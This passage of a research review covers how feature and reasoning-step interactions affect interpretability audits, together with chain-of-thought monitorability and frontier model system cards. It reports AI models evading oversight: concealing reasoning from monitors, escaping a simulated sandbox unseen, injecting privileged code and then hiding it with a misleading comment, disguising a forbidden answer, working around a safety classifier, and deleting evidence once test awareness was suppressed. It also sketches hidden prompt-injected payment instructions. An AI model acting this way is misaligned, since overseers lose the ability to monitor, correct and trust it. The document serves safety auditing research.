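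The residuals were small at the fairly late layers used for the main comparison, ranging from 1.5% to 8.2%, so single-feature scores explained more than 90% of the variation on a typical prompt. At the earliest layers tested, they ranged from 11% to 32%. The residual fell from the earliest to the latest layers in eight of nine detailed comparisons, the opposite of the trend for attention heads. This is probably partly because a change to an early layer passes through more nonlinear computation before it reaches the output.

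The residual also depended on how the researchers divided up the activation. For comparison, they rotated the 16 feature directions, which kept the same total contribution but split it among 16 different directions. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 combinations of the three main models and six tasks. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2.2% for SAE features and 12.0% for rotated directions. For number comparison in the same model, the residuals were almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

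Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions. In the table, rank fidelity is the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the held-out subsets, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Measure | Single effects only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity, average of 18 settings | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Subsets whose effect has the wrong predicted sign, average of 18 settings | 9.0% | 5.1% |
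| Rank fidelity when steering on exam questions | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Unexplained variation when steering on exam questions | 64% | 39% |

The last two rows come from a different experiment, in which Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The directions' individual effects predicted the combined effects poorly. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of the differences between subjects may be noise.

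These results offer some support for both per-feature attribution and interaction scores. Single scores ordered the subsets almost perfectly on all six tasks, leaving little for pairs to add. However, they missed up to about a third of the variation in the early layers and most of it in steering. Steering matters for oversight because developers may want to combine several directions to make a model safer, and testing each direction separately would not reliably predict their combined effect.

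A small residual also does not rule out a dangerous interaction. The AND rule for cues A (nobody reviews the logs) and B (access to a payments account) has an interaction variance of 6.25. If the prompt also contained an unrelated feature that changed the harm score by 21 points, the total variance would be about 130 and the residual would be only 5%. None of the six tasks involved deception or harm, and the experiment could test a pair of features only if both were among the 16 most active on a prompt. The results therefore describe ordinary language processing much better than rare or concealed behaviour.

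Single scores can also mislead because a feature may not have one fixed effect. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction. Features tied to static information, such as facts, had more structured effects than those tied to context-dependent operations. An auditor who measures a feature's effect on one set of prompts should therefore be cautious about assuming the same effect on others.

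### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

In an attention head, interactions are part of the arithmetic, because the attention score is the dot product of one token's query and another token's key. Suppose the first token's activation is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and the second's is a sum of features with strengths bⱼ. Multiplying out the dot product gives

attention score = sum over all i and j of aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ

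where the head's weights and the two feature directions fix the number mᵢⱼ. Each term needs both features, because it is zero if either one is absent. In practice, each activation also contains a bias and an error term for whatever the SAE failed to capture. Once these are included, the split is exact.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show how features in one layer influence features in later layers. Earlier versions treated the attention pattern as fixed, so they could show that information had moved from an earlier token to a later one, but not why the model had attended to the earlier token. The new method trains an SAE at every layer, calculates how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, and lists the feature pairs that contributed to that head's attention score.

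Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" if the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

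In a test of this explanation, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The "yellow" feature therefore has no fixed influence on the answer, since it favours "Yes" for a banana and presumably "No" for a strawberry. A per-feature score from the banana prompt would be correct for that prompt but misleading for one about a strawberry.

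In another example, the model completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant attention heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because something suppressed another token's score, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The SAE's error terms also hid part of some explanations. In one multiple-choice example, the graph showed that the model attended to an option with a "correct answer" feature, but it did not fully show how the model had computed that feature.

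Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAEs altogether. Their method starts with a property that the researcher suspects a head is matching:

1. Collect query and key vectors for pairs of tokens that match on this property, and for pairs that don't.
2. Multiply every component of the query by every component of the key, and average the results for each group.
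3. Subtract one average from the other. If the two groups are otherwise alike, this leaves only the part of the interaction due to the property.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, to identify where the queries and keys encode the property.

Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on prompts that described objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question about which box held the jam. Some attention heads used both the identity of the object and its position in the list. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The attention that did not move came from features the researchers had not identified.

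In a small artificial model, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the properties shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them cleanly. The researcher also has to know which properties to look for, so the method is useful for testing a specific suspicion, such as whether a head matches requests for money with signs of weak supervision. Kamath and colleagues' method seems better for finding combinations that nobody suspected, if the SAE has captured the features involved.

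### Gates in circuits

Researchers who study circuits often describe interactions between components as logic gates. As Heimersheim and Nanda explained, corrupting one part of a normal run finds both inputs of an AND gate, while restoring one part of a corrupted run finds both inputs of an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this difference to sort connections by gate type, and adds a third type, the additive gate, whose inputs contribute independently. Connections found only by corrupting activations belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring them belong to OR gates, and those found by both methods belong to additive gates.

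The researchers checked the gate labels on GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing which of two people received an object. They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. The results matched the expected behavior of each kind of gate. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For additive gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

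AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, a head that continues repeated patterns needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and a head that tracks the previous word. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, which suggests these heads can substitute for one another.

Additive gates contributed clearly more to the output than the other two types, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that single effects explain most ordinary behaviour. But the study does not establish what proportion of a model's connections belong to each type. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, found nearly equal numbers of all three, while two other methods found far fewer OR connections. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the corrupting search keeps many more than the restoring search, some additive connections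 will look like parts of AND gates. The researchers therefore kept equal numbers from each search, which is reasonable but does not guarantee that every label is right.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, studied ten heads from the same circuit and tested all 1,024 subsets. For each pair, they recorded the strongest cooperation and the strongest redundancy in any background. Two heads scored close to zero on their own but interacted strongly with others. Cooperation was strongest between heads that continue patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, using a quite different method, also found that these two types work together, in AND gates.

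Among the three heads that share the function of writing the answer, cooperation averaged 0.27 and redundancy 0.17, although researchers usually describe these heads as partly interchangeable. A pair can cooperate in one background and be redundant in another, so an auditor who reports only one type of interaction for each pair may leave out some of its behaviour.

### Backup heads

The best-known example of redundancy in language models is the backup heads that researchers found in GPT-2 small in 2022. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give someone a drink, three main attention heads help the model predict "Mary" as the recipient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Removing all three main heads lowered this preference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct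 contribution. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

This kind of compensation occurs in more than one circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text and found that many later-layer heads had partial backups. These backups may help explain why Butler and colleagues saw more interactions in later layers. Kamath and colleagues suspected the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to change the model's answer.

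A backup head is difficult to find because it may do nothing until the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in every individual measurement of the intact model, including activations, gradients and ablation effects. They look for backups by removing the main heads and seeing which other heads become more important.

The OR rule shows why this works. Removing cue B changes nothing while cue A is present but causes a ten-point drop once A is gone, and the difference between those two effects is the size of the interaction. Ablating a larger group of main heads changes another head's ablation effect by the sum of that head's interactions with the group, at every order. The method takes two ablation runs per head, plus two shared reference runs, so it avoids testing every combination.

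The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, did not reveal the backups. The evidence for other mechanisms is weaker. Across 12 tests, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with how much each head compensated for the loss. The user must also know which main heads to remove.

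Overseers should measure again after an intervention. If removing a component that seems responsible for harmful behaviour changes nothing, the component may still have caused the behaviour in the original model. If the behaviour stops, a backup component could still restore it on a different prompt.

Ablation results are easy to misread. Removing several features together does less damage than the sum of the single removals if the output needs all of them (an AND rule), and more if any one of them is enough (an OR rule). *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a biology model, removing three features together had less effect than the sum in 94% of cases and more in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But AND gates would also produce this pattern, so the result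 is better evidence against backup features, which follow an OR rule, than against AND gates.

### Building interactions into the dictionary

The list of directions that an SAE learns is known as its dictionary. A standard SAE can only add these directions together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples:

activation ≈ constant + sum of zᵢdᵢ + sum of zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + sum of zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

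Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and each d is a direction in the model's activations. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE therefore builds the pair and triple directions from a small set of shared components, which adds only about 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 small.

In one example, features for "star" and "coffee" are both active on the word "Starbucks". A standard SAE can either give the company its own feature or add "star" to "coffee", but the sum would look the same for any text that mentioned both. PolySAE can keep the two features and use their pair term to represent the company.

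Koromilas and colleagues tested four models with up to about two billion parameters. Individual PolySAE features improved prediction of properties such as a text's topic or language by about 8% on average. The strength of a pair term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two features appeared together, so the pair terms were not just recording common combinations. GPT-4o mini rated how well 70,000 of the pairs matched the meaning implied by their two features, and scored 12% of them above 0.9.

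However, the pair terms did not improve reconstruction accuracy overall. PolySAE had a lower reconstruction error than the matching standard SAE in only three of 12 comparisons. It therefore seems to describe much the same information, using pairs where a standard SAE would use extra features.

The steering results also support PolySAE's individual features more than its interactions, because the researchers added two single-feature directions without the pair term. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 small mention the Keystone pipeline, whereas the matching directions from a standard SAE made it mention a different one. Across 324 prompts, PolySAE's directions raised the probability of the intended word, compared with no steering, in 71% of cases.

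A pair term in PolySAE also differs from Ma and colleagues' residual because it describes how two features combine to form an activation at one layer, while the residual concerns how removing features affects the final output. Two features could have a large pair term and still have additive effects on the output if the later layers responded linearly.

### When a combination has its own feature

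One argument for per-feature attribution is that a dangerous combination may have its own feature. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for "unsupervised access to money" as well as features for cues A and B. If the later layers use that feature, the ten points of harm become its main effect instead of an interaction.

Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn features for whole phrases alongside features for their parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) supports this with evidence that features in large dictionaries are often combinations of simpler ones. A second SAE, trained on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features, explained 55% of the variation among those directions with a dictionary of only 2,304 simpler features, about four of them active at a time.

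Ma and colleagues' rotated directions also show that the size of the interactions depends on the choice of features. Features may differ even between two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image encoder, allows that one SAE's feature may be split across several features in another SAE trained from a different random starting point. An auditor would then need several scores with the second SAE but only one with the first.

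An auditor can't rely on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) having a feature for each combination that matters. A dictionary of a million features has about 500 billion possible pairs, so nearly all pairs must lack their own feature. SAE training also rewards accurate reconstruction on average, and a feature for a combination that appears in one prompt in 10,000 would improve that average little. An auditor is most likely to have missed these rare combinations in testing.

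Even if the feature exists, someone has to recognise what it means, which may be difficult if it is active on only a few examples. Removing it also might not remove the harm, because the separate features for A and B would still be in the activation and a later layer could combine them again, much as a backup head takes over from a main one.

The choice of dictionary matters less if the auditor scores things people can change, such as sentences in a prompt. If an agent causes harm only when a prompt contains two particular sentences, those sentences interact regardless of which features an SAE finds inside the model. A claim about whether harm depends on an interaction among internal features only makes sense for a stated dictionary. The auditor can check the claim by predicting the effects of removing new combinations of that dictionary's features.

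## Attributing answers to steps of written reasoning

Attribution can also treat each sentence in a chain of thought as a feature. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment, for example, an overseer may want to know which sentence of its reasoning led to it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) prefer sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps.

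Researchers have measured a sentence's influence in four main ways:

- Resample the chain. The model goes back to just before the sentence, writes something else and continues to a new answer.
- Block attention to the sentence, so that later tokens can't draw on it directly.
- Truncate the chain after the sentence and make the model answer immediately.
- Delete the sentence, run the model on the remaining text, and fit equations to the changes in the probability of later sentences.

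### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains of thought from a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

For resampling, they generated 100 continuations at each sentence. They then compared the final answers from continuations that kept the sentence with those from continuations that replaced it with one of a different meaning. Sentences expressing plans or doubt, including backtracking, changed the answers more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations.

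Truncation gave a different ranking, in which calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a calculation can change what the model would answer at that point, even when an earlier plan had made the calculation almost inevitable.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In its 13th sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and far more of the continuations from there reached the right answer. Truncation missed this turning point, probably because the model had not yet done the conversion.

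Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time throughout the network and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider this substantial because blocking attention is meant to measure only direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. But the two methods must often give different results for a particular pair of sentences, and an auditor who used only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

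### Linear equations between steps

Resampling a chain of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, generates no new text. It deletes each sentence of the prompt and the chain in turn, using one model pass per deletion to measure how the probability of every later sentence changes. A 144-sentence chain with a six-sentence prompt takes about 150 passes.

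AttriCoT fits one equation for each sentence in the chain:

average log probability of the sentence's tokens = constant + sum of the scores of the earlier sentences that are present

Deleting one sentence at a time gives just enough measurements to determine the scores. Unless the user adds a penalty that shrinks the scores, each one equals the drop from deleting that sentence. The equation then fits the data perfectly even if the sentences interact strongly, so a good fit doesn't show whether their effects add up.

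Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets covering school and competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each sentence, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier sentences, choosing those with the highest scores, and measured how far the log probability of the sentence fell. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Higher numbers mean the method was better at finding the sentences the model relied on.

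| Model | AttriCoT | AttriCoT with some pairs deleted | Masking method from *Thought Anchors* | Best result from asking a model to rank sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 232.4 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 218.6 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 139.7 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 168.0 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT also did best on nearly all the other combinations of model and dataset. But the test suits AttriCoT, because both the test and AttriCoT's scores measure how deletions change log probability, whereas the masking method measures changes in the whole distribution of possible next tokens.

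The influence scores of prompt sentences were high at the start of a chain, fell as the reasoning developed, and partly recovered in the second half. Wei and colleagues think the models may have been checking their answers against the question, but haven't confirmed this.

The paper names two limitations: linear equations can express only simple relationships, and deleting one sentence at a time is a crude test. The version in the third column also deletes some random pairs of sentences, but it still fits only one score per sentence. The extra data improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%. The small gain doesn't show that interactions between sentences were small, because the equations had no terms for them.

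### Steps written after the answer has settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used truncation to find when a model settles on its answer. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on four sets of maths, logic and science problems.

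Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, a point Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text after the boundary often contained doubts and new checks, but the model's answer rarely changed.

To test whether these later steps mattered, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems by up to five. The model still gave its original answer 95% of the time when 20% of the numbers after the boundary were changed. When 20% of the numbers before the boundary were changed and the later text was removed, it gave its original answer 61% of the time. When 50% of the numbers were changed, these figures were 72% and 27%.

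This comparison is uneven because the model still had its original early reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but had no correct copy of the early numbers when those were wrong. Altering half the numbers in the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so that text had some influence. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later steps may also serve purposes their test can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence. They did not study agents that use tools, whose work may not lead to a single final answer.

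Still, a monitor shouldn't be reassured by every sentence that looks like a check. If an agent has already settled on a payment, a later "let me make sure this is allowed" may be unlikely to stop it. Scalena and colleagues also trained small classifiers to find the boundary from the model's activations. The classifiers detected the boundary either where it occurred or within the next two sentences in 62–99% of chains, depending on the model and dataset. Using them could spare an overseer from rerunning the model at every sentence.

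### Two sentences with the same premise

Suppose an agent's chain of thought contains the sentence "Nobody will review this payment" and later "The transfer won't be checked". The probability that the agent makes an unauthorised payment is 0.9 if either sentence or both are present, and 0.3 if neither is. Deleting one sentence leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores 0. Deleting both lowers it by 0.6. The interaction is

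0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6

This is an OR rule, like the one for two cues in a prompt. The next table shows scores from several methods, all measured as changes in probability. The resampling row assumes that if the agent doesn't write the first sentence, it still states the premise later in 90% of continuations.

| Method | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one sentence | 0 | 0 |
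| Truncating the chain | 0.6 | 0 |
| Resampling | 0.06 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Deleting one sentence at a time does not reveal that the premise tripled the probability of the payment. Resampling is almost as misleading here. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs refinement for cases like this, where any one of several causes is sufficient.

Truncation finds the premise but credits only its first appearance, so a reader might think that deleting that sentence would help. When the agent needs two different premises, truncation credits only the later one. If the probability stays at 0.3 until both are present, the second premise gets credit for the full 0.6 increase and the first gets 0. A sharp commitment boundary is therefore weak evidence that a single sentence settled the answer, because that sentence may only be the last of several necessary steps.

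Shapley values flag both copies but, as with the two cues, don't show how they combine. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate Shapley values for mathematical expressions in the worked examples in a user's prompt. They defend treating the expressions separately by arguing that strong redundancy between them is rare. That may hold for short worked examples, but models often repeat steps in their own reasoning. The computation for the base-16 problem, for instance, included a second check of the conversion to decimal.

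None of these four studies measures how two reasoning steps interact, that is, how they jointly affect a third step or the answer. Bogdan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues score every pair of sentences, but each score measures the effect of one sentence on the other.

A 144-sentence chain has 10,296 pairs, so measuring the full chain, every single deletion and every double deletion would take 10,441 passes. Resampling requires 14,400 continuations, and each takes much longer than a pass because the model has to generate text, so computation is not the main obstacle. AttriCoT samples pairs at random and would probably miss the two statements of the repeated premise, since any given pair has only about a 1 in 70 chance of being sampled. But Wei and colleagues note that their equations could include logical combinations of sentences, such as a term for "at least one of these two is present".

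An auditor could also group sentences that state the same thing and delete each group as a whole. This takes only one pass per group and would catch the repeated premise if the grouping were right. It wouldn't find two different premises that are harmful only in combination.

### Deleting a step from a connected argument

The sentences of a chain are harder to separate than the cues in a prompt, because the model generated each one with the earlier ones as input. Suppose the agent continues with "So I can send it without approval". If an auditor deletes both statements of the premise, this conclusion remains. Without restating the premise, it may keep the probability of payment high, as another copy of the premise would.

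Deleting sentences from a finished chain therefore tends to underestimate the influence of early steps whose conclusions appear later. It also leaves a gap in the argument, which the model might treat as an error or try to repair. Blocking attention leaves the text intact but forces the network to process it in a way it never did in training, which Bogdan and colleagues list as a limitation.

Resampling produces natural text because the model rewrites everything after the change. It suits an investigator who wants to know whether the agent would have made the payment without having a particular thought. Deletion is better for finding what in the existing text still supports the decision. Measuring interactions by resampling would be harder, since removing the first premise changes whether the second one appears. The auditor would have to control whether each premise appears, for example by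 rejecting every continuation that restates a removed premise.

Truncating the reasoning avoids gaps in the argument, but the researchers must add a phrase that makes the model answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that this phrase may push the model to commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

All these methods can score only the sentences a model writes. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

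The institute tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, estimates a similar limit, probably 15–40 minutes. The uncertainty is large because the model solved almost everything in the test.

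The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because these models were following instructions, the test doesn't show how often a model would conceal something without being told to.

Monitoring a model's actions is not a dependable substitute for monitoring its reasoning. In the institute's least secure simulated sandbox, where a monitor saw only the models' actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tests used a pre-release version without safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

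Training helps explain the trend. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined models' ability to reason without writing and to control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without writing, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction is linked to unwritten reasoning.

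Older results were more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning reduced monitorability only slightly at the scale then tested. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. But GPT-6 Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

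The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It is unclear whether it would work as well on a frontier model.

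If the model reached a harmful decision without writing down the reason, interaction scores can't recover it, because deleting pairs of sentences will reveal no more about that reason than deleting single ones. A simple first check is to remove the whole chain and see whether the model gives the same answer. If it does, the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach that answer. Scalena and colleagues excluded the chains where the model was already correct without reasoning, so their results don't show how common this is. If the answer changes, the written reasoning mattered, but it could still leave out something important.

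The auditor should also test the prompt, which AttriCoT already includes in its equations, and could use internal features as further evidence. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to make the payment, and the agent's reasoning never mentions it. Deleting the instruction but keeping the finished reasoning might not change the agent's decision, because that reasoning already supports the payment. The auditor would need to delete the instruction and have the agent write its reasoning again.

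## Audits of frontier models

Developers now examine the internals of their models before release, partly to find reasoning that the models don't write down. Anthropic reports this work in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first of these to include methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs.

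The auditors read SAE features to see which concepts are active while the model works. They also build vectors by recording activations on prompts that describe a test and on similar prompts that don't, then subtracting one from the other. They can use such a vector as a probe to measure how strongly the model represents being tested, or suppress it while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Some audits also use attribution graphs, which show the links between features. The 2026 cards add an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, though it sometimes invents details.

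### Signs of concealment

The clearest evidence of concealment comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners. During training, the auditors monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged a transcript when one of these features was more active than in about 99% of a reference set, had Claude group the flagged transcripts, and read the most worrying groups themselves. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria.

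In another case, an early version of the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment, it wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. An auditor who read only the comment might have accepted this innocent explanation, but features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

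A second cover-up was easier to see. The model accidentally came across an answer it had been instructed not to look up, and submitted it. It then widened its confidence interval to keep the answer from looking suspicious. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written out its plan, so a monitor reading the reasoning could have caught it. Anthropic saw neither kind of cover-up in the final version.

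A feature's label is not enough to establish what the model intended. When a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

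Later models show a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. The July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test results will overstate its safety. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave, but it mentioned being tested in over 80% of its responses. Features for fake or suspicious content had also become more active on such prompts during training.

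A model's awareness of being tested does not always appear in its text. Anthropic examined automated audit conversations with Mythos Preview, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. Signs of this awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without being written out, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs.

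*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, argues that such assessments underestimate test awareness. It also warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. The same concern applies to the 7.6% figure, since the verbaliser was an earlier version of the model it described.

To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, the auditors suppressed ten SAE features and four contrast vectors related to it in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the same kind of experiment with four contrast vectors, and the Mythos Preview card reports one with three.

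| Model | Test | Effect of suppressing one vector at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 honeypot prompts | Misaligned actions rose from 0 to at most 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 prompts about sabotaging research | Misaligned actions rose from 0 to a few percent |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Prompts about financial crimes | Misaligned actions stayed at 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, and blackmail | Misaligned actions stayed near 0 |
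| Opus 4.6 | Automated audit conversations | One vector caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Automated audit conversations | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly help with misuse |

In one honeypot scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that a compliance scan might uncover its misconduct and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refused to do so and did not mention a test. After the auditors suppressed a vector representing being in a test, it deleted the files.

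Suppressing ten random SAE directions caused no misaligned actions on the honeypot prompts, so disturbing the model's activations probably does not by itself explain the increase in such actions. Even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%. However, Anthropic cannot rule out that some of the vectors represented both awareness and ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have removed both.

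### Features tested one at a time

The interpretability sections of the Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview system cards report no interaction scores. The auditors suppressed awareness vectors one at a time. They sometimes used gradients to find SAE features that caused an output in Mythos Preview, but gradients estimate each feature's effect separately. Attribution graphs come closer to describing combinations, but two links into the same feature do not show whether the output needs both sources or only one.

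The nearest thing to a combined score is Anthropic's sum of the activations of four awareness-related features, computed on 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention testing, the sum distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. Adding terms for pairs of features might have improved the prediction, or the four features might contain little relevant information.

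Suppressing one vector at a time can miss redundancy. In the blackmail test of Opus 4.6, suppressing a test-awareness vector nearly eliminated written mentions of being tested, but descriptions of the model's activations still indicated unwritten awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The model may represent the test in several ways, any of which is enough to affect its behaviour (an OR rule). False alarms may also have inflated this share, because Anthropic counted a transcript if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested awareness.

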